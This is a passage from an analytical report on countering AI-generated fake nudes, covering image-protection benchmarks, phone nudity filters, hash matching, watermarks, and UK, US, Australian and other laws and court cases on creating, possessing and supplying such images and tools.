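*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier protections against fake nudes, which neither *Copying As Defense* nor *VETO* did. It used 648 AI-made pictures of clothed adults who don't exist and an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less nudity and exposed skin in the result. The designer of a protection has to assume which part of the photo an attacker will edit, so *BODYBENCH* also tested what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong.

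| Protection | Score when the assumption is exactly right | Score when it is slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Unprotected photos score 0.49 in the first column because many edits failed anyway. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection there, and DiffVax left visible noise on the photo. AdvPaint worked well, but its score fell to 0.28 as the mismatch grew. Qiwei and colleagues say that protection succeeds only when the assumption is exactly right. That seems too strong a claim for AdvPaint, since 0.74 is still far better than 0.15, but a real user can't know how large the mismatch will be.

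PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint also made the face much less recognisable, cutting a similarity score from about 0.6 to 0.1. Qiwei and colleagues accept that this could reduce the harm but don't think it is enough when the picture is still sexual. They conclude that no technical countermeasure is ready for people to use. VETO might change that, but someone would first have to test it on this task.

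### The work of protecting every photo

On the newer models, *Copying As Defense* takes 11 to 13 minutes per photo, or at least 18 hours for an album of 100. It also requires a copy of the editing model and a computer that can run it. For VETO that model is FLUX.2, which needs a large graphics card even when compressed. The person at risk therefore needs hardware as good as the abuser's, or a company that does the work for them and sees their photos. Friends and schools would also have to protect the pictures they post. Nobody can update the protection on a photo that others have already saved, so an attacker can wait for a new model.

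Protection made for local models may also fail against hosted ones. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that earlier protections spoiled edits by a local Flux model but not by commercial services. Grebe and colleagues say their own method tricks a hosted service's moderation into refusing the photo. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) similarly relies on a service, which a local model doesn't have, to reject altered photos.

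Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, object that the burden of protection falls mainly on users. They ask whether developers could train a model to produce a meaningless pattern when given a protected photo. Their first version, built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, lost this behaviour after one round of hostile training. A tougher version kept it for all 20 rounds they tested, but it reproduced unprotected pictures less faithfully, at 25.7 decibels instead of 30.9, which is about 3.3 times as much squared error. This loss of quality would affect every user. Kang and colleagues call their result "a delay", not security. They also assume that the attacker can't get an unprotected copy of the components they changed, but older models without such protection are already online.

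### Nudity detection on a child's phone

A phone can check pictures without sending them anywhere by running a nudity filter that blurs or blocks whatever it flags. In September 2026 the British government said it would make such filters compulsory for children. Under the three principles in the government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send nude images, including through the camera and other companies' apps. The filters must be on by default, and only an adult who has proved their age should be able to turn them off.

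The announcement followed three months of talks with Apple and Google. Stanciuc's *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (2026) reports that neither company's system blocks nude images across the whole device. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, welcomed the companies' "significant commitments" but said they fell short. AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) argues that Apple's tools are already robust and that its latest system extends them. The government has given no date for the law and may reconsider if the companies act first.

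The announcement includes no accuracy figures. The three public filters described earlier caught between 72% and 96% of pornography, though Apple's and Google's may do better. If a blackmailer pressed a child to take five pictures, a filter that caught 96% would still have an 18% chance of missing at least one, assuming its mistakes were independent. That is much better than no filter, but it falls short of the government's aim of making such images "impossible". A filter that wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless pictures would also stop ten of a child's 2,000 harmless photos, perhaps including one of a rash meant for a doctor.

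Privacy experts warn that the plan means scanning on the device, according to Stanciuc. The software would have to examine private pictures, and once it is on every phone, a later government could require it to look for other material or report what it finds. Adults would also have to prove their age before taking a lawful nude picture of themselves. Supporters reply that a filter that blocks a picture without reporting it reveals nothing about the child, and that parents can't be expected to find the right settings themselves. Both arguments have merit. A law could address much of the privacy objection by banning reports from the filter and record-keeping by the age check, though a future parliament could remove those limits.

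The government is mainly concerned with grooming and blackmail. It cites a rise in sexual extortion cases reported to the IWF's Report Remove service, from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025. But a filter that can't distinguish fakes from photographs could also stop a fourteen-year-old from viewing or sending a fake nude of a classmate on a phone. This is probably the plan's main relevance to AI images. The plan wouldn't stop an adult who has passed the age check, and the law Stanciuc describes covers phones and tablets, not the gaming computers on which people run local models.

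### Matching images without sharing them

Hash matching helps once an image is known. Software reduces the picture to a short fingerprint, or hash, that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses it. In a simple version, the software shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Two fingerprints $a$ and $b$ differ by

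$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} |a_i - b_i|$$

A resized copy's fingerprint might differ from the original's in three digits, while the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 on average. If the software counts up to 10 differences as a match, and each digit were as random as a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. Fingerprints of real pictures are less random than that, so false matches would be more frequent, and practical systems use more elaborate fingerprints.

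StopNCII.org, the takedown service, creates the fingerprint on the victim's device. Participating companies compare the fingerprint with images that users upload. They don't receive the picture itself, so the victim doesn't have to show it to more strangers.

But a newly generated picture isn't on any list until somebody reports it. Each new picture of the same person has its own fingerprint, so matching one doesn't catch the next. A home computer that takes four seconds per picture could make 43,200 in two days. Matching works best against repeated posting of the same image, which can be among the most distressing parts of the abuse. It can't find an image on a private disk, which is one reason some countries have made it an offence to create such images.

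### The 48-hour rule

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal requirement, says in a notice reprinted as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) that the requirement covers deepfakes and copies of the reported image.

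The victim has to start the removal process. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, requires a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person did not consent. The form is short, but a victim may have to complete one for every site, and some will hesitate to give their name to a site that hosts such pictures. The process also has few checks against false requests. A platform with 48 hours to act may remove a lawful picture because that is safer than investigating.

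According to Qiwei and colleagues' summary, the Act covers a picture only if it shows exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts and the person is identifiable. It therefore probably doesn't cover many of Grok's bikini edits.

There is little evidence from the first months. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims where to complain if a platform misses the deadline. These steps suggest that the agency takes the duty seriously, but they don't show how many images platforms have removed or how quickly. As noted earlier, activity on deepfake forums did not fall after the House passed the Act, but those data end eight months before the removal duty began, so they can't answer these questions either.

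### Watermarks, detectors and labels

A watermark is a mark, often invisible, that a developer adds to AI-made pictures. A detector looks for this mark or, if there is none, for other traces of AI. Suppose the watermark is a code of 48 digits, each 0 or 1, and the detector requires at least 41 to match. By the same coin-toss arithmetic as for hashes, an unmarked picture would pass by chance about once in three million times. Finding the mark is therefore strong evidence that a picture is AI-made, but its absence is little evidence that the picture is real if the maker could have used a local model.

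Grebe and colleagues point out that someone can run an editing model at home without any watermarking, and that a watermark may not survive later edits. Some researchers try to build the watermark into the model's weights. Kang and colleagues cite one such method, SleeperMark, which is designed to persist after fine-tuning. Even if it works, people can still use older models that lack it. Detectors that look for other traces don't need a watermark, but their results are less certain, especially with real photos that someone has digitally undressed.

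A correct label also does little to protect the person depicted. It may help convince an employer that a picture is fake, or help police tell a new victim from an AI-generated child. But classmates who pass around a fake nude may already know it is fake, so a label would not necessarily stop them.

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues that the rule addresses a threat of deception that never really materialised, and that it harms honest users, because others can now accuse them of using AI at all. The claim that deepfakes "aren't really much of a problem" is hard to accept for sexual images after the Grok episode, though labels would hardly have helped, because those images did their harm without deceiving anyone. Masnick is writing mostly about text, but the point about honest users also applies to pictures. An illustrator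 who follows the rules will have marked work, while an abuser can still make unmarked images with an older local model. If people come to expect a mark on AI images, an unmarked fake may look more believable.

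## Laws and court cases about what a person makes or keeps at home

Takedown rules and image matching work only once an image starts to spread. A legislature has to make it a crime to create or keep a fake if the law is to cover one that never leaves its maker's computer. England and Wales did this for fake nudes of real adults in 2026, four years after an official adviser recommended against it. In the United States, a constitutional right to keep obscene material at home limits some laws of this kind, even when the pictures appear to show children.

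### Why the Law Commission stopped at sharing

In 2022 it was an offence in England and Wales to share a private sexual photo of someone in order to distress them, but the offence didn't cover a photo altered to look sexual. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, proposed in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) that sharing an intimate image without consent should be a crime, whether the image is real or fake and whatever the motive. It advised against punishing people who make such an image but don't share it.

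Victims' groups and others told the Commission that making such images may be common and can cause similar harm. The Commission still concluded that most of the harm arises when someone shares the image or threatens to. It also rejected a possession offence, because people could become criminals by forgetting where they had stored an old picture, and the police could not act on every report.

In the full report, the Commission also argued that an offence of making a deepfake would be hard to enforce and would interfere too much with the maker's freedom of expression. *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022) explains the second reason. The Commission accepted that making a deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy, but thought that someone who never learns of it suffers little or no harm.

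Allen finds this inconsistent, because the Commission also said that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in any intimate image case. Allen argues that if the act itself is wrong, then making the image is already wrong. The inconsistency is less serious than it sounds. Drink-driving is a crime because it often causes harm, yet prosecutors don't have to prove that a particular drunk driver hurt anyone. Allen has a stronger point about secret photographs, since the Commission wanted to punish taking one even if the victim never finds out. The Commission answered that a secret photo invades privacy more tangibly than a fake does. A photo does reveal the person's actual body, but that difference matters less once a fake is good enough for others to believe it.

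Parliament at first followed the Commission. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share deepfakes or threaten to share them, but not to make them. Campaigners kept pressing for a stronger law, and in January 2025 the government announced a new offence of making them. *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, by the criminal lawyer Reece-Greenhalgh, reports the campaigners' argument that people who discover such images feel violated even if nobody has shared them.

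The offence became law in the summer of 2025 as section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act, but ministers did not bring it into force for months. When asked about the delay, the justice minister Levitt (2026) said in *Intimate Image Abuse* that the authorities need time to manage the effects of new criminal laws. Public anger over Grok, a hosted service, apparently ended the delay. Davies-Jones (2026), in *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*, told the chair of the Commons justice committee that the government had signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January 2026. The regulations brought the section into force on 6 February. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* also attributes the timing to Grok. The offence applies equally to images made with local models.

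### Creating and requesting a fake

Under *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*, as the section is headed, a person commits the creation offence if three things are true:

1. They intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person.
2. That person does not consent to its creation.
3. The creator does not reasonably believe that the person consents.

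For the offence to apply, the image must look like a photograph or film and appear to show an adult in an intimate state. The offence applies even if nobody else sees the image, and regardless of the software used. A picture of an invented adult is not covered, because there is no real person whose consent is needed.

Because the Act covers only images that look like photographs, it also avoids some of the difficulties with Kirkpatrick's principle, which would let a painter depict someone in ways that a model's user could not. It prohibits a handmade fake that passes for a photo but allows a model's obviously drawn cartoon of a politician. The offence also excludes edits that add neither nudity nor a new person, such as brightening a nude photo of a partner.

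An accused person can avoid conviction by proving a "reasonable excuse", which the Act doesn't define. While the bill was still before Parliament, Reece-Greenhalgh reported that similar attempts to limit the offence had failed, so the defence seems to have been a late concession. The government must publish a review of how the defence is working within two years.

Only magistrates can try the offence, and the maximum sentence is currently six months in prison, with or without a fine. The Act also treats the image, and anything containing it, as something the offender used to commit the crime, so a court can take away the computer that holds it.

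Requesting a fake is a separate offence with the same maximum sentence. It applies whether or not anyone makes the image, and wherever the person asked is. It covers general appeals to strangers and accepting an offer, so it fits the request boards described earlier. A request also leaves evidence outside the requester's home, which private creation usually does not.

Reece-Greenhalgh sees a problem in the Act's failure to define "create". For indecent images of children, English courts have interpreted "making" to include downloading a file. If "creating" means only producing a new image, a suspect can say that somebody else made the picture and sent it. The police would then have to reconstruct the picture's history from the suspect's devices. A local model may make that easier, because the program, the adapters and the prompts may be on the same disk as the picture.

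Time limits make enforcement harder. Prosecutors must bring a case within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence. If someone made a fake in March 2026 and the police first found it in 2030, it would be too late to prosecute that person for making it. A possession offence would largely avoid this problem, because possession continues as long as the person keeps the image. A committee of MPs has called for a possession offence covering non-consensual intimate images. According to New Law Journal, the committee mainly wanted to force platforms to delete copies, about 10% of which stay accessible in the UK.

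Reece-Greenhalgh also worries about criminalising adolescents and young men who experiment without meaning to hurt anyone or publish the result. The concern is reasonable, but the new offence covers only images that appear to show adults. Making or possessing an indecent image of a child was already a crime, so a 14-year-old who fakes a nude of a classmate falls under those older laws. An 18-year-old who fakes one of a fellow student may fall under the new one. In either case, police and prosecutors can decide that education would do more good than a trial.

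### Pornography that is illegal to keep

Since 6 November 2026 it has also been a crime in England and Wales to possess certain kinds of pornography, whether or not the people in it consented. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for the public, lists three kinds: strangulation or suffocation, penetrative sex between certain relatives, and sexual activity in which at least one person is, or pretends to be, under 16. The maximum sentence for possession is three years for the last kind and two years for the others. Publishing any of them carries up to five years.

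These offences apply to images whose subjects appear real to a reasonable person. A photorealistic picture of two invented adults would therefore seem to count, even if its maker generated it at home and showed it to nobody. Someone who took part in the act shown has a defence, subject to other conditions, but the user of an image model can't use it because nobody took part. Other defences cover people who had a legitimate reason for having the image, who hadn't seen it and had no cause to suspect what it contained, or who received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People who already owned such images had to delete them before the law took effect.

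The government argues that these kinds of pornography normalise behaviour that is harmful or illegal in real life, such as child sexual abuse. Its guide cites no research on the size of that effect. Adult performers object that the law could criminalise consensual work and destroy their income. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms have already removed large amounts of material and tightened their checks. Platforms have an incentive to remove lawful work too, as they do with takedown requests.

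The penalties are hard to reconcile with those for fake nudes. Keeping a realistic strangulation scene between two invented adults can bring up to two years in prison, while making a fake nude of a real colleague can bring six months, although only the colleague can be wronged. The difference is defensible only if violent pornography increases violence.

### Making, keeping and sharing in other countries

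Most countries that have acted against sexual deepfakes of adults began by punishing distribution. A smaller but growing number also punish creation, according to Bailie (2026) in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The maximum prison terms below come from that briefing, except those for England and Wales.

| Place | Making an image | Related acts |
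|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7 years | 3 years for possessing, buying, saving or watching one |
| Florida | 5 years | 5 years for possessing one with intent to promote it maliciously |
| Victoria, Australia | 3 years | 3 years for distributing one |
| South Australia | 2 years | 2 years for distributing one |
| Netherlands | 1 year | 1 year for possessing one, 2 years for distributing one |
| Texas | 1 year | 1 year for distributing one |
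| England and Wales | 6 months | 6 months for requesting one |
| Australia, federal law | No separate offence | 6 years for transmitting one, 7 if the sender also made it |
| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | No separate offence | 2 years for publishing one |

South Korea goes furthest, since watching a sexual deepfake can lead to prison. Punishing viewers as well as makers might reduce demand, but it also exposes far more people to prosecution, including some who opened a link out of curiosity. In the three-country survey described earlier, people who had deliberately viewed such images outnumbered those who admitted making or sharing them, or threatening to, by more than five to one.

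Australia's federal law takes nearly the opposite approach. The core offence is transmitting the image, and it is more serious if the sender also made the image. Someone who makes a fake and keeps it on a home computer doesn't commit the federal offence, but several states have made creating one a crime. New South Wales and Victoria now punish it with up to three years in prison.

Maximum sentences are a poor guide to what happens in practice. South Korea's maximum for making a fake is 14 times England's, but a maker there isn't necessarily more likely to be caught. The European Union's minimum standard so far covers only sharing fakes and threatening to share them, which member states must make crimes by June 2027. Scotland and Northern Ireland plan to make creating a fake an offence, as England has. Denmark has proposed giving people a copyright-like right over their own voice and image,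 although critics there doubt that copyright is the right legal tool.

### The American right to keep obscene material

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but not obscenity. Material is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals by community standards to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A state can punish people who sell such material, but in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not punish a man for keeping three reels of obscene film at home. The Court said that states have "no business" dictating which books or films people enjoy alone at home.

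Later cases kept this right narrow. It does not cover importing obscene material or carrying it across state lines, even for private use. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban the private possession of sexual images of real children. Ohio was trying to protect the children abused to make the images, rather than the viewer's mind, as Georgia had been.

In 1996 Congress banned sexual images of children who don't exist. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, which covered pictures that were not obscene and whose production had harmed no child, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In 2003 Congress passed a new law against obscene images of minors that applies even if the minor does not exist.

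*United States v. Anderegg* tested that law on images allegedly made with a local model. Lee (2026), writing for the appeal court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, says prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed Stable Diffusion on a laptop and used it to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with sending them to a child under 16. In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* but let the other three stand.

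On 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision. In the full opinion, published in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges rejected the government's two arguments that *Stanley* did not apply. The first was that Anderegg had used interstate commerce, because he downloaded the software from the internet and his computer had crossed state lines. But the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The second was that *Stanley* protected only pornography showing adults, but the judges read the decision as depending on the films being in a private home, not on what they showed.

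The government then gave four reasons for treating virtual images like real ones, but the judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of them in 2002.

| The government's argument | The Supreme Court's answer in 2002 | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers can use the images to groom children | The state can't ban material for adults because a child might see it | The images look far more real |
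| The images encourage or normalise abuse | The link to actual abuse is too remote | The appeal judges found the research inconclusive |
| A ban would shrink the market for images of real abuse | If fakes were as good, producers would switch to them and avoid the risk of prosecution | Developers may have trained models on images of real abuse |
| Fakes make it hard to prove that a picture shows a real child | The state can't suppress lawful speech to reach unlawful speech | Fakes can now be almost impossible to tell from photographs |

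Better technology has strengthened the last argument the most. In 2002 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the state might have a compelling reason to ban some virtual images if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people for real ones. Judge Lee, in a separate opinion that Judge Kolar joined, observed that some experts think this may already have happened, and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. The judges had "some misgivings" but considered themselves bound by the older decisions. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

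Lee's point about training data is new and could matter for any open-weight model. If developers or people who fine-tune models create demand for images of real abuse, even a picture of an invented child may depend on the abuse of real children. But the accidental presence of such images in a dataset doesn't show that anyone produced them to train a model. Prosecutors did not make the argument in this appeal, so the court had no evidence for assessing it.

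The decision offers limited protection. Anderegg still faces the production charge, so the government can try to imprison him for making images that he has a right to keep. People who get such images from others are also at risk. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports that another federal appeal court rejected a First Amendment challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children. In practice, the right mainly protects people when prosecutors find an image but can't prove how it got there. A local model weakens that protection if its files show that the owner made the picture. The appeal court did not have to decide whether the Constitution protects someone who makes such an image purely for private use.

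### A real person in the picture

The government conceded that Anderegg's images did not depict any actual child. The result could have been different if they had, because *Osborne* lets the state act to protect real children even when the material is kept in a private home. When the Supreme Court struck down the 1996 ban, it did not rule on a separate provision banning innocent photos of real children that someone has altered to look sexual. It did say that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that way closer to photographs of abuse.

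Someone who uses a local model to undress a neighbour's child in a photo therefore can't safely rely on *Anderegg*. The same reasoning seems to apply if the person trains a LoRA adapter on the child's photos and generates entirely new pictures. Those pictures wouldn't be edits of a single photo, but the child would be just as recognisable and would have the same interest in stopping them.

The outcome is less clear when the picture shows an adult. A law against making a fake nude of a colleague differs from the law in *Stanley* because it protects the colleague, not the maker's mind. The Court also said in *Stanley* that other cases might present compelling reasons to override the right. But *Osborne* relied on the abuse of children and the market for recordings of it, and neither exists when someone privately fakes a picture of an adult. The law would need another justification, such as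 the depicted person's privacy or the risk that the picture leaks.

Many fake nudes of adults are probably not obscene in the legal sense, and a state needs a stronger reason to ban speech that is not obscene. Florida and Texas, which punish production even if the image is never shared, may have to show such a reason to defend their laws. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act largely avoids the problem because it punishes publication and threats but not private creation. British and South Korean legislators have more freedom to decide that protecting the person depicted matters more than the maker's privacy.

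### How private images come to light

Anderegg's alleged conduct came to light because he used Instagram. In October 2023 its owner, Meta, reported to NCMEC that an account had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images, with an explanation of how they were made. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg and searched his home. The Independent reports that they found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them showing child sexual abuse. If he had only kept the images on his laptop, which is all the possession charge concerns, Meta would have had nothing to report. He has not been sentenced, since the appeal concerned only whether one charge could go to trial.

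Other recent cases also involved more than private creation. In Adelaide, an 18-year-old used AI to turn a teenage girl's graduation photo into pornography and shared the results through several accounts on X. He pleaded guilty and was the first person prosecuted under Australia's federal deepfake law, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). His victim told the court she had first seen her graduation photo on a pornographic website. She said the images were fake but "the impact they had is painfully real".

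IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that the judge found the man had no malicious motive. Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports that he was sentenced to two years and three months in prison but avoided immediate jail under a release order. Federal law allowed up to seven years for transmitting such an image when the sender had also made it. If he had kept the pictures to himself, the federal offence would not have applied and his victim might never have known about them.

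When someone targeted a British woman with fake accounts, AI-made intimate images and threatening packages, she suspected an abusive former partner. DNA evidence identified a childhood friend who had comforted her when she confided in him, according to Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (2026). The images alone might not have led anyone to him. Talker News' *Woman victim of deepfake porn by family member helps change law* (2026) reports that a court sentenced another man to two years and two months after he made deepfakes of his sister-in-law. A London man also went to prison after using AI to remove children's clothes in photos, according to IBTimes UK's *Paedophile Who Used AI To Remove Children's Clothes in Photos Was Bailed* (2026).

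It is unclear whether any of these four offenders used a local model. Creating or sharing a fake is usually the same offence whatever software was used, so prosecutors have little reason to establish where it ran, and reporters may just write "AI". The software in Anderegg's case is known because he allegedly described it in the messages that Meta reported. Convictions therefore can't show how much abuse depends on local models, and they are even weaker evidence of whether a safeguard would have stopped it.

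Cases like these also overrepresent people who drew attention to themselves. Reece-Greenhalgh expects that police will usually discover private creation only while investigating something else, or when another person gets access to the maker's device. The threat of prison may then do little to deter people. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people a year make fakes at home, the police learn of 1% of them, and half of those cases end in conviction. That is 50 convictions, or one for every 200 makers. Even if every convicted person received the English maximum of six months, the expected sentence for each maker would be less than one day.

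A creation offence can still be useful when few makers are caught. Some people will obey it because it is the law, and others will stop once they learn that a joke about a colleague could be a crime. Allen argues that it also sets a standard and gives victims a new option. If a woman finds fakes of herself on her partner's laptop, she can go to the police even if he hasn't shared them. The offence is much less likely to stop a determined person who works alone and expects nobody to look.

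Police could find more private images by searching more homes or requiring computers to report their contents, but that would expose many innocent people's files. Investigations that begin with a published image are less intrusive, but IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymous accounts, dependence on platforms' data and national borders can delay British cases involving Grok. With a local model, investigators need the device and a lawful reason to seize it.

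## Laws aimed at those who make, supply or host the tools

Police rarely learn about a picture that someone makes at home, but an adapter or nudification app often has a public page. Several legislatures have therefore targeted the people who build and spread these tools. Some of the laws cover only tools made for abuse, while others can also cover developers of general tools that lack reasonable safeguards.

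### Making or supplying a nudification tool in England

Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for making fake nudes. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 calls such a tool a "generator of purported intimate images", meaning a thing for creating these images or helping someone create them. As in the creation offence, the images must look like photographs or films of a real adult in an intimate state. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form". The last phrase seems broad enough to cover a LoRA adapter, although an adapter does nothing until other software loads it.

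Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the maker built or supplied the tool for this use. They don't have to prove what the maker was thinking. An adapter's name, its sample pictures and the forum where its maker advertised it could be relevant. The test makes it harder to pretend that an obviously sexual adapter was meant for portraits. Many cases will be less obvious, though. Hardly any of the celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai had the tag "nsfw", and a court could reasonably disagree with a prosecutor about what those without it were for.

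The offence doesn't depend on anyone having made a picture. Someone who trains an adapter at home for this purpose has made a generator, even if they never share it, and faces up to three years in prison. The maximum for using it to make a fake nude is six months. The higher maximum is defensible because one adapter can produce thousands of pictures, but the police are no more likely to find a private adapter than a private picture. Possessing a generator is not in itself an offence under this section.

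Consent matters only as part of a defence. The Act's wording seems to make even a tool for people who want fake nudes of themselves a generator. Its maker can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop anyone using it on people who hadn't consented. A hosted service could require proof that each photo shows the account holder, but the developer of a local tool can't rely on such a check. The Act doesn't specify whether filtering the training data would be enough, or whether developers who can't control a tool after release should keep the tool on their own servers.

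Other defences cover the prevention and investigation of crime, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Act has no general defence for research. A university group that trained an adapter on a volunteer's photos to test a safeguard would have to argue that it was preventing crime, or that locking the file away was a reasonable step.

If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who agreed to it or knowingly let it happen is guilty too. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also follow the notification rules for sex offenders. The Home Office published its guidance for chief constables, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The guidance is non-statutory, so it may influence which cases officers pursue but can't change what the offence covers.

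### Tools for making AI-CSAM

Section 72 of the same Act creates a stricter offence for tools that make AI-CSAM. It covers possession as well as making, adapting and supplying, and the maximum sentence is five years. Downloading and keeping such a model would therefore be a crime even if its owner never ran it. In late July 2026, the official text still listed the section as not yet in force.

People who possess or supply such a tool have a defence if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Possessors also have a defence if someone sent them the tool without being asked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. There is no "all reasonable steps" defence, which makes sense because a tool designed for this purpose has no lawful customers.

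A Home Office factsheet explains why existing law wasn't enough. Making, possessing and sharing AI-CSAM were already crimes, but a model fine-tuned to produce it was not illegal. Someone who held only the model could have argued that the police had found no illegal image. Offenders were selling such models and training them on particular children. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims of abuse.

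The government can also let chosen organisations possess these tools for testing. Some researchers would then not have to use the lawful substitutes described earlier. But ministers would decide who may test, and an independent critic of a developer may find it harder to get permission than a large charity would.

### Whether a general-purpose model counts

The AI-CSAM offence almost certainly doesn't apply to an ordinary open-weight model. It covers only things "made or adapted" for creating abuse images, and the Home Office factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Even a developer who carelessly left abuse images in the training data would not have made the model to create them.

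Section 99 is less clear. A reasonable person would probably not think that Black Forest Labs made FLUX for undressing people, especially as the company filtered nudity out of the training data. The answer might differ for a general photo editor whose maker advertised that it could remove clothes. An intermediate case is a developer who releases a capable model with no filtering, expects some people to misuse it and never mentions nudity. The harm may be foreseeable, as Kamachee and colleagues argue, but on the most natural reading that developer is not guilty, because foreseeing a use is different from making the model for it.

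The English offences mostly target what people build from general models, rather than the models themselves, so they do little about someone who needs only a general editing model and one photograph.

### Arkansas and reasonable safeguards

Arkansas lets people sue the developer of a general tool. The Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), known as Act 827, makes it a crime to knowingly create or distribute a realistic sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent. If someone does so, the state's attorney general can sue the provider or developer of the image generator, provided that two conditions hold:

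1. The technology works from prompts and made all or most of the picture.
2. The provider or developer "did not have reasonable safeguards in place" against such pictures.

This resembles how negligence law treats other products. Unlike the English offence, it doesn't depend on what the tool was for, and the developer apparently doesn't have to prove that it took every reasonable step. But the Act doesn't define "reasonable". A developer could point to filtered training data and tests before release. The attorney general could reply that fine-tuning quickly removes many such safeguards, and that the developer never tested for this.

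The Act treats victims' lawsuits differently. Anyone harmed by an unlawful deepfake can sue the provider or developer of the technology used to make it, and also recovers legal fees if they win. This part of the Act doesn't mention safeguards, so, read literally, it would make a careful developer liable for a stranger's deepfake, even if the stranger had first retrained the model. A court might apply the safeguards condition to these lawsuits too, or decide that whoever retrained the model was the real developer. Until one does, the risk is hardest on small developers, who can't easily afford to defend such a case.

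A 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature would require generation services and platforms to obtain and verify the depicted person's consent before distributing fake intimate images, and would protect those with reasonable safeguards. This approach would suit hosted services much better than local models.

### Minnesota's ban

The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting people use it to "nudify" an image. To nudify means to show an intimate part that the original didn't show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belonged to an identifiable individual. The law also prohibits advertising such software or letting someone download it. These bans apply regardless of why or how carefully someone built the tool.

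The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

The ban may not cover many local models, because it exempts software that needs the user's "technical skill", which the law defines as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill to direct the output. Photoshop clearly qualifies. Someone who downloads weights, picks adapters and adjusts a chain of settings can argue that a local model does too. But installing a program is different from directing what it draws, and a local editor that undresses a photo on a one-line instruction needs little skill once it is running, so the case for exemption weakens as local tools become easier to use.

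That distinction fits the evidence on friction, but it also means that the law may ignore the tool a determined abuser prefers.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. *Nudification stories*, by Masnick and Moody, quotes xAI's argument that nothing limited the law to the harm. xAI said the law applied regardless of consent, knowledge or sharing, and had no protection for companies that police misuse and no exceptions for art, medicine or politics. It said the law therefore covered shirtless men, medical illustrations and pictures that users made of themselves.

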